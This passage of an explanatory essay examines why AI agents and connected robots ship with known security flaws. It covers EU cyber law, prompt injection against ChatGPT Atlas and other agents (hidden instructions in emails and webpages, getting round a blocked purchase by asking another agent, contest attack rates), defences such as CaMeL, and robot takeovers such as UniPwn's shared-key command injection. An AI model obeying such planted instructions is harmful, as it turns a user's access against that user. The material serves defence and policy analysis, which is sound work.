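Microsoft nevertheless halted much of its work in 2002 to look for flaws. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), an employee recalls explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him the book *Writing Secure Code*. On 15 January 2002, Gates told the company's 47,000 employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now their highest priority.

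The next month, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002), the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system so that staff could get training and review existing code. Managers expected the halt to last a month, but it lasted nearly two. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reports that more than 8,500 engineers took part and that Gates put the cost at over $100 million.

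Gates gave no figure for the return, so the reasons the effort was worthwhile have to be inferred from the circumstances. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* says he considered it vital to .Net, Microsoft's new plan to sell services over the web, because customers would not use such services without trusting them. Attacks had also made Microsoft's insecurity visible, since customers who couldn't inspect the Windows code could still notice an infected computer. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* says Windows systems around the world were under siege at the time.

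Microsoft also had little to lose from a two-month delay, because a business whose programs all ran on Windows was unlikely to switch to a rival over it. Lock-in rewards a company for rushing into a market, but once customers are locked in, the company can delay with less risk of losing them. A start-up with a few months' cash and several competitors doesn't have that protection.

Some observers doubted that the promise meant much. The Register suggested that it might be another "PR smokescreen", and Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argued that Microsoft would have to earn trust through results. Ten years later, Silicon UK reported that experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become significantly harder to compromise. The halt can't account for all of that improvement, because Microsoft kept working on security throughout the decade.

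### Making the seller pay

Laws can make a company bear more of the harm it causes. They can also set the same minimum security standard for every seller, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act attempts both. It entered into force in December 2024, and its main rules apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers of connected products will then have to assess security risks and, subject to that assessment, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that they must also manage vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The Act treats a home robot, its app and the cloud service it depends on as one product. It doesn't cover the whole AI industry, because a chatbot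 that people use only through a browser doesn't count as a product.

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Companies generally don't have to report a flaw that their engineers have found but no attacker has used, so the reports will show little about how often companies ship products with weaknesses they know about.

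ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether a fine changes a company's behaviour depends on how likely the company is to be fined. In the example above, the company has no reason to spend anything on security until its own loss from a breach exceeds about $3.7 million. If it bears $1 million of the damage and risks a $9 million fine, regulators would have to impose that fine after roughly 30% of breaches to make security spending financially worthwhile.

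The Act also relies heavily on manufacturers to assess their own products. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that most products need no outside examiner. For some products the law calls "important", manufacturers can do their own assessment only if they follow recognised standards, which are not yet available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* schedules more standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main rules apply.

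The main rules of the EU Cyber Resilience Act do not apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. A company with a stock of insecure robots therefore has a good reason to sell them before then.

### Whether AI makes certificates go stale

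Products that meet the Act's requirements will carry the CE mark, which could give buyers the information that Akerlof's car buyers lacked. In *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents will soon make the mark misleading. In his view, the law assumes that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know its product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that repairs keep pace with discovery.

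He thinks the Act can still work if the first assumption fails, because a company with too many flaws to fix can document which ones it fixed first and why. The failure of the other three is more serious. An AI agent might find a serious flaw a week after the assessment, in a product that nobody has changed. Yet the Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, however much attackers have improved.

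Mayoral-Vilches argues that repairs no longer keep pace with attacks, citing a public dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He acknowledges that the dataset contains only flaws that attackers exploited, now under 1% of published flaws, and that most of the fall happened before capable AI agents existed. He repeated the analysis on the EU's vulnerability database, but 1,628 of the 1,632 records he used also appear in the American catalogue, so this adds little independent confirmation.

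The paper is right that a single assessment becomes less informative as attackers improve, but it exaggerates when it calls the certificate "false the week after it is signed". By the paper's own account, the Act certifies that a manufacturer follows a process, which includes repairing new flaws without delay. That duty applies to a flaw an AI agent finds in the second week, even if nobody reassesses the product. However, the Act can't guarantee that even a prompt repair will arrive before an attack.

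Mayoral-Vilches would certify products only while an AI defender keeps testing and protecting them. His company, Alias Robotics, sells such a defender. In the company's controlled tests, the defender cut the share of attack objectives achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. He describes the undefended robots as conformant, but every humanoid of that model shared the same built-in keys, and the mower had a service that anyone could use without logging in. An honest risk assessment should catch both mistakes before sale, so these two cases support enforcing the ordinary rules more than replacing them.

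The European Commission has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend, though not in reply to this paper. When it published guidance on the Act, it said that AI models with cybersecurity skills made it more important to implement the Act quickly and correctly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* sides with the critics, calling the Act's assumptions outdated and its mandates unworkable, and proposes a simpler successor that uses AI.

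### Machines, courts and insurers

Robots that can injure people face further rules. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory in January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect a machine's software from outside corruption and ensure that a cyberattack can't disable or bypass its safety functions. In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone these provisions until December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the relevant standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to comply twice.

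The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for factory robots, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them.

Liability applies after harm has happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. In judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property but not purely financial losses, so a hospital whose website went down under traffic from hijacked robots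 would need another legal basis for a claim.

Insurers could encourage security earlier by charging careless companies more, but they can also decline to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover has to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a stronger reason to invest in security. But if it can't pay, it may go bankrupt and leave the people it harmed with nothing.

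## AI agents that obey instructions hidden in what they read

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Companies can fix ordinary flaws once they decide to pay for the repair, but nobody has a patch that removes this one. Prompt injection is therefore a good test of whether companies launch AI products with serious weaknesses they already know about.

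### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to go through her unread email and list anything urgent. The agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that operates the mailbox for it. The program combines instructions from the company that sells the agent with the woman's request and converts them into a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that represent words or parts of words. The model extends this sequence by predicting one token at a time until it has produced a command to open the mailbox. The program carries out the command and adds the text of the emails to the end of the same sequence, and the model continues predicting from there.

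One email is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the woman's bank statements to him. He needs only her email address to attempt this, not a password. The model receives his words in the same form as the company's instructions and the woman's request. If his words make a forwarding command the most likely continuation, the model produces one. The program has no way to check whose words led to the command, so it sends the statements.

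Developers usually put markers between the parts of the sequence and train the model to favour text marked as coming from the company or the user. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the problem in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. (The centre doesn't publish his surname.)

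Attackers can also put instructions in places other than email. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* describes coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic that developers had built into automated work on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In some cases, outsiders could put instructions in the notes that accompany a proposed change to a program, and the model would follow them. For a robot, the instructions could be on a sign in front of its camera.

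### Why databases could fix this problem

David C wrote his article because security engineers kept comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that they know how to prevent. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and a careless programmer makes it paste whatever the visitor types into a database command written in a language called SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and may be able to copy the whole customer list.

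A parameterised query prevents this. The site gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a name, so it searches for the fragment of SQL as a surname and does not run it. This works because a database handles commands and stored data differently, which gives the programmer a boundary to enforce. A language model has no such boundary because it processes every token in the sequence the same way.

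Even an agent that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from everyone else's would still have to decide when to act on what other people wrote. If a user asks it to buy the ingredients in an online recipe, she wants it to act on a stranger's text. If her manager emails to ask for a file, she may want the agent to send it. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be safe from instructions hidden there, but it wouldn't be very useful. It has to judge which requests its user would approve, and an attacker can write one that looks like those.

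None of this proves that a fix is impossible. David C wrote about *current* models, and said there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection. CyberScoop went further, describing the problem as impossible to eliminate entirely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that he considered measures such as marking outside text "doomed to failure", but he recommended marking as a way to make attacks harder. He warned against filters that look for forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

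David C compares these attacks with SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. SQL injection did not peak until around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, even though the problem had a complete fix. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

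### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an attacker can trick into using authority the attacker lacks. In the example above, the stranger uses the woman's agent to get into a mailbox he can't open himself. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check who is asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check.

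David C advises designers to assume that the attack will sometimes work. They should ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and then restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He likes a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then lose access to anything a stranger shouldn't control. Operators should also log what the agent does, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts may reveal them. If the remaining risk is too great, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

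### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, on 21 October 2025. Users could import their saved passwords, and paying customers could have the agent shop or book appointments on sites where they were logged in. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that instructions hidden in a webpage or an email could lead the agent to steal data or take actions the user didn't intend. The company had done thousands of hours of red-teaming, but wrote that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". The next day its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

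OpenAI released its agent with a weakness it knew about, and in that sense deployed it faster than it could be secured. The evidence comes from the company's own launch announcement, which is rare. It also suggests that OpenAI did not think its agent was impossible to hack.

OpenAI had other safeguards meant to limit the harm. At launch the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications on the computer. Users could keep it logged out of their accounts. On sensitive sites such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Willison tested the pause on GitHub and on a bank's site, and the agent carried on after he had switched to another application. He approved of the logged-out mode but thought the logged-in mode left ordinary users with security decisions they shouldn't have to make. Fortune (2025) reported that by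 23 October several people had posted examples of successful attacks.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, describes the company's own search for attacks. OpenAI had trained a language model to act as the attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacker wrote a hidden instruction and sent it to a simulator, which returned a record of how the Atlas agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker then revised the instruction and tried again several times before settling on a final version. One planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

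OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. The updated agent flagged the planted email, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic. Aikido sells security testing, so he had little commercial reason to play down its value.

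By March 2026 the company's advice was close to the NCSC's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the best attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people, so filtering out malicious text is about as hard as detecting a lie. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine message about an office reorganisation but was designed to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outsider. It worked 50% of the time in testing. The test used one email and one user request that suited it well, and it targeted ChatGPT's research feature, so the result is weak evidence about the average attack or about Atlas.

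Five months later the security company Zenity showed that attackers could still hijack Atlas. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that a browser's "same-origin policy" normally stops one website from interfering with another. An agent gets around that separation when it reads one site and then acts on others through its owner's logged-in accounts. In Zenity's demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and the agent ended up messaging all the user's WhatsApp contacts. Zenity also hijacked Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and used it to copy the contents of an inbox.

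Atlas had the strongest protections of any product Zenity tested, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. When the researchers tried to make Atlas buy a tablet on Amazon, OpenAI's safeguards blocked the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, and the assistant did. Limiting one agent may therefore achieve little if it can ask another agent with different limits to take the blocked action.

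The sources disagree about whether OpenAI fixed the problem. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws Zenity reported to OpenAI in January were still unpatched. OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to the newer ChatGPT app. Both could be right, since better protection can make an attack harder without removing the weakness. SecurityWeek says there is no easy patch because the attack uses what the agent is built to do, which is read pages and act on them.

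By then, OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026. The Next Web (2026) describes the decision as part of a plan to merge several products into one, so the shutdown isn't evidence that OpenAI gave up on browser agents. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the replacement supports downloads and account logins. Atlas's agent couldn't download files at launch, so OpenAI relaxed one of the original limits while the weakness that justified it remained.

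### What the attack contests measured

Demonstrations show only that an attack is possible, but two public contests measured how often attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing confidential information or taking a forbidden action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a contest about hidden instructions only. Its participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, aiming to manipulate them without the user noticing.

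| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | He and Zharmagambetov |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | About 3.2 |

Agents that read outside material are at particular risk, as the 2025 contest showed. Attacks typed directly to the agent had a success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in third-party material. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates can't be shares of all attempts, because the paper's overall rate of 12.7% is far above the 3.4% in the table. They are probably shares of whole conversations or averages across tasks. The comparison between direct and hidden attacks is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

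Every model in the 2026 contest failed some of the time, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a seventeenfold difference, so developers can evidently make these attacks much less likely, even if they can't rule them out. Both companies have since released newer models, and the organisers plan quarterly contests because the results go out of date quickly.

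The last row of the table doesn't show whether agents became more or less safe between the contests, because the contests used different models, tasks and rules, and the 2025 figure combines direct attacks with hidden ones.

Contests like these have an advantage over many tests of defences because the attackers can adapt. A filter trained on 500 known attacks might stop 500 similar ones and still fail against someone who studies it for an afternoon. Attackers can design an attack around a defence once it is published, which is the problem that gives *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) its title. The study tried stronger, adaptive attacks on published defences against prompt injection and "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules), and got past them. A developer's claim that a defence stops nearly everything is therefore weak evidence unless the attackers in the test knew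 about the defence and had time to work on it.

### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time is still a threat because the attacker can try repeatedly. Willison makes the same point when he writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance over 100 attempts is about 39%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it is about 59% after ten attempts.

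The attempts probably aren't independent, though, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of job, and attacks always succeed on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who can reach only one kind of job, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of success however many times he tries. But an attacker who can try all 100 is certain to find the vulnerable one, and can then exploit it repeatedly.

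Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. The reorganisation email that OpenAI described worked half the time on the same request, so an attack that fails once may succeed if repeated. Attackers can also learn which attacks work best and reuse them. When the organisers of the 2025 contest tested models on a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries. Ten independent attempts at the contest's overall rate of 12.7% would succeed at least once only about 74% of the time, so the selected attacks must have been stronger than average. A criminal can build a similar collection and leave out the thousands of failed attacks that lower the average.

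Defenders can also learn from repeated attacks, because hundreds of similar attempts are easier to notice than one. OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users at once, which Willison considers a real advantage. A company that blocks a new attack within an hour can prevent most of the attempts that would have followed.

An attacker who doesn't care which users he harms can put his instructions on one popular page and wait for agents to visit it, without having to repeat the attack. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, he will hijack 50 on average. If the agents respond independently, the number will usually be close to 50. If they tend to obey or refuse together, the average is still 50, but he might usually hijack none and occasionally thousands.

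### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The damage from hidden instructions depends on what the agent can do as well as how often it obeys them. OpenAI compares a well-designed agent to an employee who handles refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the employee sometimes, so a separate computer system caps the size of the refunds.

Least privilege applies the same idea to the agent's tools. The woman could let her email agent read messages and write a summary, but not send anything. The stranger might still corrupt the summary, but he couldn't make the agent email him her bank statements. The agent would also be unable to answer her mail. It could draft replies for her to send herself, but this protects her only if she reads them before sending them.

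OpenAI offers a stricter version of this trade through Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, described in its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The company announced it on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The setting turns off certain tools that an attacker could use to extract data from a conversation. Users who don't turn it on keep those tools and the associated risk. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that the setting disables the tools deterministically, so the protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack.

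A less drastic protection, called Safe Url, checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for permission. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail before this stage because the model refuses. However, CyberScoop reports that researchers found a way to bypass human approval in some of the coding tools on GitHub.

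CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, is a more ambitious design that lets an agent use powerful tools while controlling where information can go. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the method. One language model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a plan as a short computer program. Another model reads the outside material but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and who is allowed to read it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against a written policy and allows or refuses the action.

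Suppose the woman asks the agent to find the price in a plumber's email and send it to her sister. The planning model, which never reads the email, writes four steps: find the email, extract the price, look up the sister's address in the contacts, and send the message. If the plumber has hidden an instruction in the email to send the bank statements too, only the reading model receives it, and that model can't add a step to the plan.

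Separating the two models isn't quite enough. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the email, an attacker could supply a false address without changing the plan. The labels guard against this by showing that the address came from the plumber, so a policy can refuse to send private documents to it.

If the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right, an injected instruction can't change the plan or send information where the policies forbid, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. But the information itself can still be false. The plumber's email could lead the reading model to report the wrong price, and a fake review could persuade an agent to recommend a bad vacuum cleaner. Stuckey named biased shopping advice as one thing attackers might want, and a policy about where data may go wouldn't prevent it.

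The protection also makes the agent somewhat less useful. If the woman asks the agent to "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the planning model can't write a plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. If she asks it to pay an invoice, the account number comes from an outsider, so a strict policy will block the payment or require her to confirm it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, with "comparable task performance". This is encouraging, but "comparable" could include a modest loss, and an average over test tasks may not reflect how often real users want an agent to act on what it reads.

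Companies that adopt CaMeL also have to write and maintain the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some features of Python make a plan hard to analyse before it runs. This weakens any guarantee about where information will go. *CaMeLoT* aims to make such analysis possible. *Operationalizing CaMeL* still describes CaMeL as a useful addition to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which parts of a computer a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a proper message from one that contains stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

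All these designs depend on ordinary software to enforce their limits, and that software has flaws too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other programs. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 published vulnerabilities in software that uses the protocol, 21 of them critical or high in severity. One was in an Anthropic connector that could restrict an agent to a single project's files. The connector didn't check file locations properly, so an attacker could get at files outside the project. Such flaws at least have patches, and Anthropic fixed this one in December 2025. The sample is small and covers only reported flaws.

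### Whether phishing is a fair comparison

Defenders of AI agents can point out that nobody has solved phishing after decades of deceptive emails, yet hardly anyone thinks businesses should give up email. Businesses train staff, filter messages, limit what each employee can do and accept some losses. OpenAI likens prompt injection to online scams, and Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that defending agents is "far more like defending the humans inside an organization" than like securing ordinary software.

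The comparison with a human employee is a good argument against demanding perfect security. If a company would hire a person to handle refunds, knowing that customers will sometimes lie, it would be inconsistent to reject an agent merely because someone might fool it. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would.

But agents differ from employees in ways that matter to an attacker. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, but every copy of an agent runs the same model, so an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on his own copy for weeks without alarming anybody. Willison adds that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, and an AI system can't be held accountable in that way. An agent can also be logged in to a person's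 email, bank and shops at once, so a single mistake may expose more than most employees could.

Browser agents also offer less benefit than email, which businesses can't easily do without. Gulf News reports that few people have adopted AI browsers so far, partly because the agents are slow. Eriksen told Nolan that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off makes sense for everyday users yet. The case for accepting the risk, as people do with email, is much stronger for an agent that summarises public webpages and can't log in to anything than for one that orders groceries from a logged-in account. A successful attack on the first agent would give the attacker very little.

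## Robots that can be taken over through their connections

Connected robots are already common in homes. The security researcher tokay0 monitored one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million Shark robot vacuums, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Yarbo sells robots for about $5,000 that mow lawns and clear snow. The researcher Andreas Makris estimated that flaws he found affected more than 11,000 of them, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026). An engineer writing his own remote control for DJI's Romo vacuum found that he could reach 6,700 of them, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. DJI had started selling vacuums only the previous autumn.

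Humanoid robots are much more expensive. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) puts the price of a Unitree G1 at $20,000 and describes research labs and universities as its typical users. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* reports that some police departments also have Unitree robots.

The figures for home robots count machines that outsiders could see or estimate, so they aren't sales totals, and they omit every brand that nobody has examined. At least two of the figures exist because DJI's and Shark's servers gave outsiders information about machines they didn't own.

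### Setup, app, cloud and updates

A robot vacuum usually has no keyboard, so its owner connects it to the home Wi-Fi by typing the password into a phone app. The app often sends the password to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The robot has no record of the owner's phone yet, so its maker needs another way to tell that phone from a stranger's. Requiring the owner to press a button on the robot during setup would work, because someone in the street can't reach it.

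*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) examined three consumer robots. Two of them, the Hypershell walking exoskeleton and the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner, accepted commands from any Bluetooth device in range. The window cleaner's range could be about 70 metres.

The phone app helps attackers because anyone can download it and take it apart. HOBOT's app contained the credentials it uses to reach a cloud platform. Hypershell's app exposed the password to a company mailbox with an estimated 3,300 internal support emails, some of which contained recovery codes for payment accounts.

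A cloud account lets an owner start a robot from work, so the maker's servers have to check which robots each customer may control. The third product in the study, a Hookii lawnmower, contained the same login as every other Hookii mower. Hookii had also left the default administrator password on the server that relays messages to its mowers. The researchers could list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them.

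Software updates give an attacker the most complete control over a robot, because an update can replace the programs that protect everything else. A maker can guard against fake updates with a digital signature, which any robot can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Hypershell instead used a checksum, a short number calculated from the update's contents. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the update can calculate a new one. Functional safety is a poor guide to security for the same reason, since it deals with accidents rather than attacks.

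### UniPwn and the key that every robot shared

Researchers have found weaknesses in all four of these connections in humanoid and four-legged robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The best-known attack, UniPwn, used the Bluetooth setup. Makris and Kevin Finisterre published it on 20 September 2025. It gave an attacker root access to Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range but didn't need the owner's password or any earlier access to the robot.

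The attack exploited three design mistakes. Unitree encrypted the setup messages but put the same key in every robot (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could therefore send setup messages to all the others. The setup program then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into an operating system command without checking them, so an attacker could enter a command in place of the password. Finally, the program ran the resulting command with root access.

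Correcting any one of these mistakes would have helped. An attacker who bought a G1 would have learned how to attack only that robot if each one had a different key. If the program had treated the password only as text, commands hidden in it would not have run. If the program had been given only the privileges it needed, the attacker might have controlled just the Wi-Fi settings instead of the whole machine.

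According to GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the built-in software, or firmware, of all Unitree models also comes from a single codebase. This explains how one mistake got into so many products. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to cover an entire robot product line.

Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning that a hijacked robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. This is plausible because the robots all contained the same key, which a hijacked robot could use to take over the others.

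Unitree was slow to respond. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* gives both April and 14 May 2025 as the date of the first attempts to warn the company. The researchers tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses. IEEE RAS reports that Unitree stopped replying in July, and the flaws were still unpatched when the researchers published them. According to Ammon News, Unitree said on LinkedIn on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

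An affected robot that Unitree sold in August 2025 therefore had a serious flaw that researchers had already reported. Such dated records are needed to show that companies deploy systems with known weaknesses, which is one reading of the claim that AI and robots are deployed faster than they can be secured. This record shows that Unitree kept selling a product with a known flaw, but not that Unitree knew of the flaw at launch.

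It is less clear whether Unitree's fixes reached every robot. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) showed the technology reviewer Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree dog through its Wi-Fi password. The demonstration doesn't prove that the fix failed, because a dog with old firmware would behave this way even if Unitree had fixed the flaw in newer versions.

### What the G1 sent to its maker

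Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) also call the G1 a "trojan horse" that secretly sends data to servers in China. The evidence for this is mixed. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent reports to two servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Each report held about 4.5 kilobytes of data on the robot's battery, joints, orientation and running programs. The robot could also have sent data from its microphones, camera and laser scanner, but the researchers acknowledged that their limited inspection did not confirm that it did.

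The paper's figures for the volume of data are hard to reconcile. It gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits a second for one server, or roughly 77 megabytes in ten minutes, but two or three reports of 4.5 kilobytes would total less than 15 kilobytes. Either the higher rate was a brief peak or the robot was sending a lot of data that the researchers did not identify. A company that sells robots to police departments should be able to tell owners which it was.

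### Other ways into Unitree's robots

Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (February 2026) described two flaws that he and Ruikai Peng had found in Unitree's Go2 robot. The first let anyone on the same local network send the robot a program without logging in. The attacker could link the program to a button on the robot's handheld controller, so that it ran with root access whenever somebody pressed the button. The link survived a restart, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026). The second flaw was in the Android app, which lets owners assemble actions from ready-made blocks and stores them in a database on the phone. An attacker who altered that database could make the robot run his own code.

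Unitree encrypted its firmware updates with key material that an attacker could obtain, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). The attacker could then alter an update, and a robot would accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling on 26 February 2026.

In a talk at the annual hackers' congress of the German association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao said that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management had let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also got root access through prompt injection against the robots' AI agent. If the cloud claim is right, attackers did not need to be near a connected G1 to take it over.

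### UniBLEed and the missing ownership check

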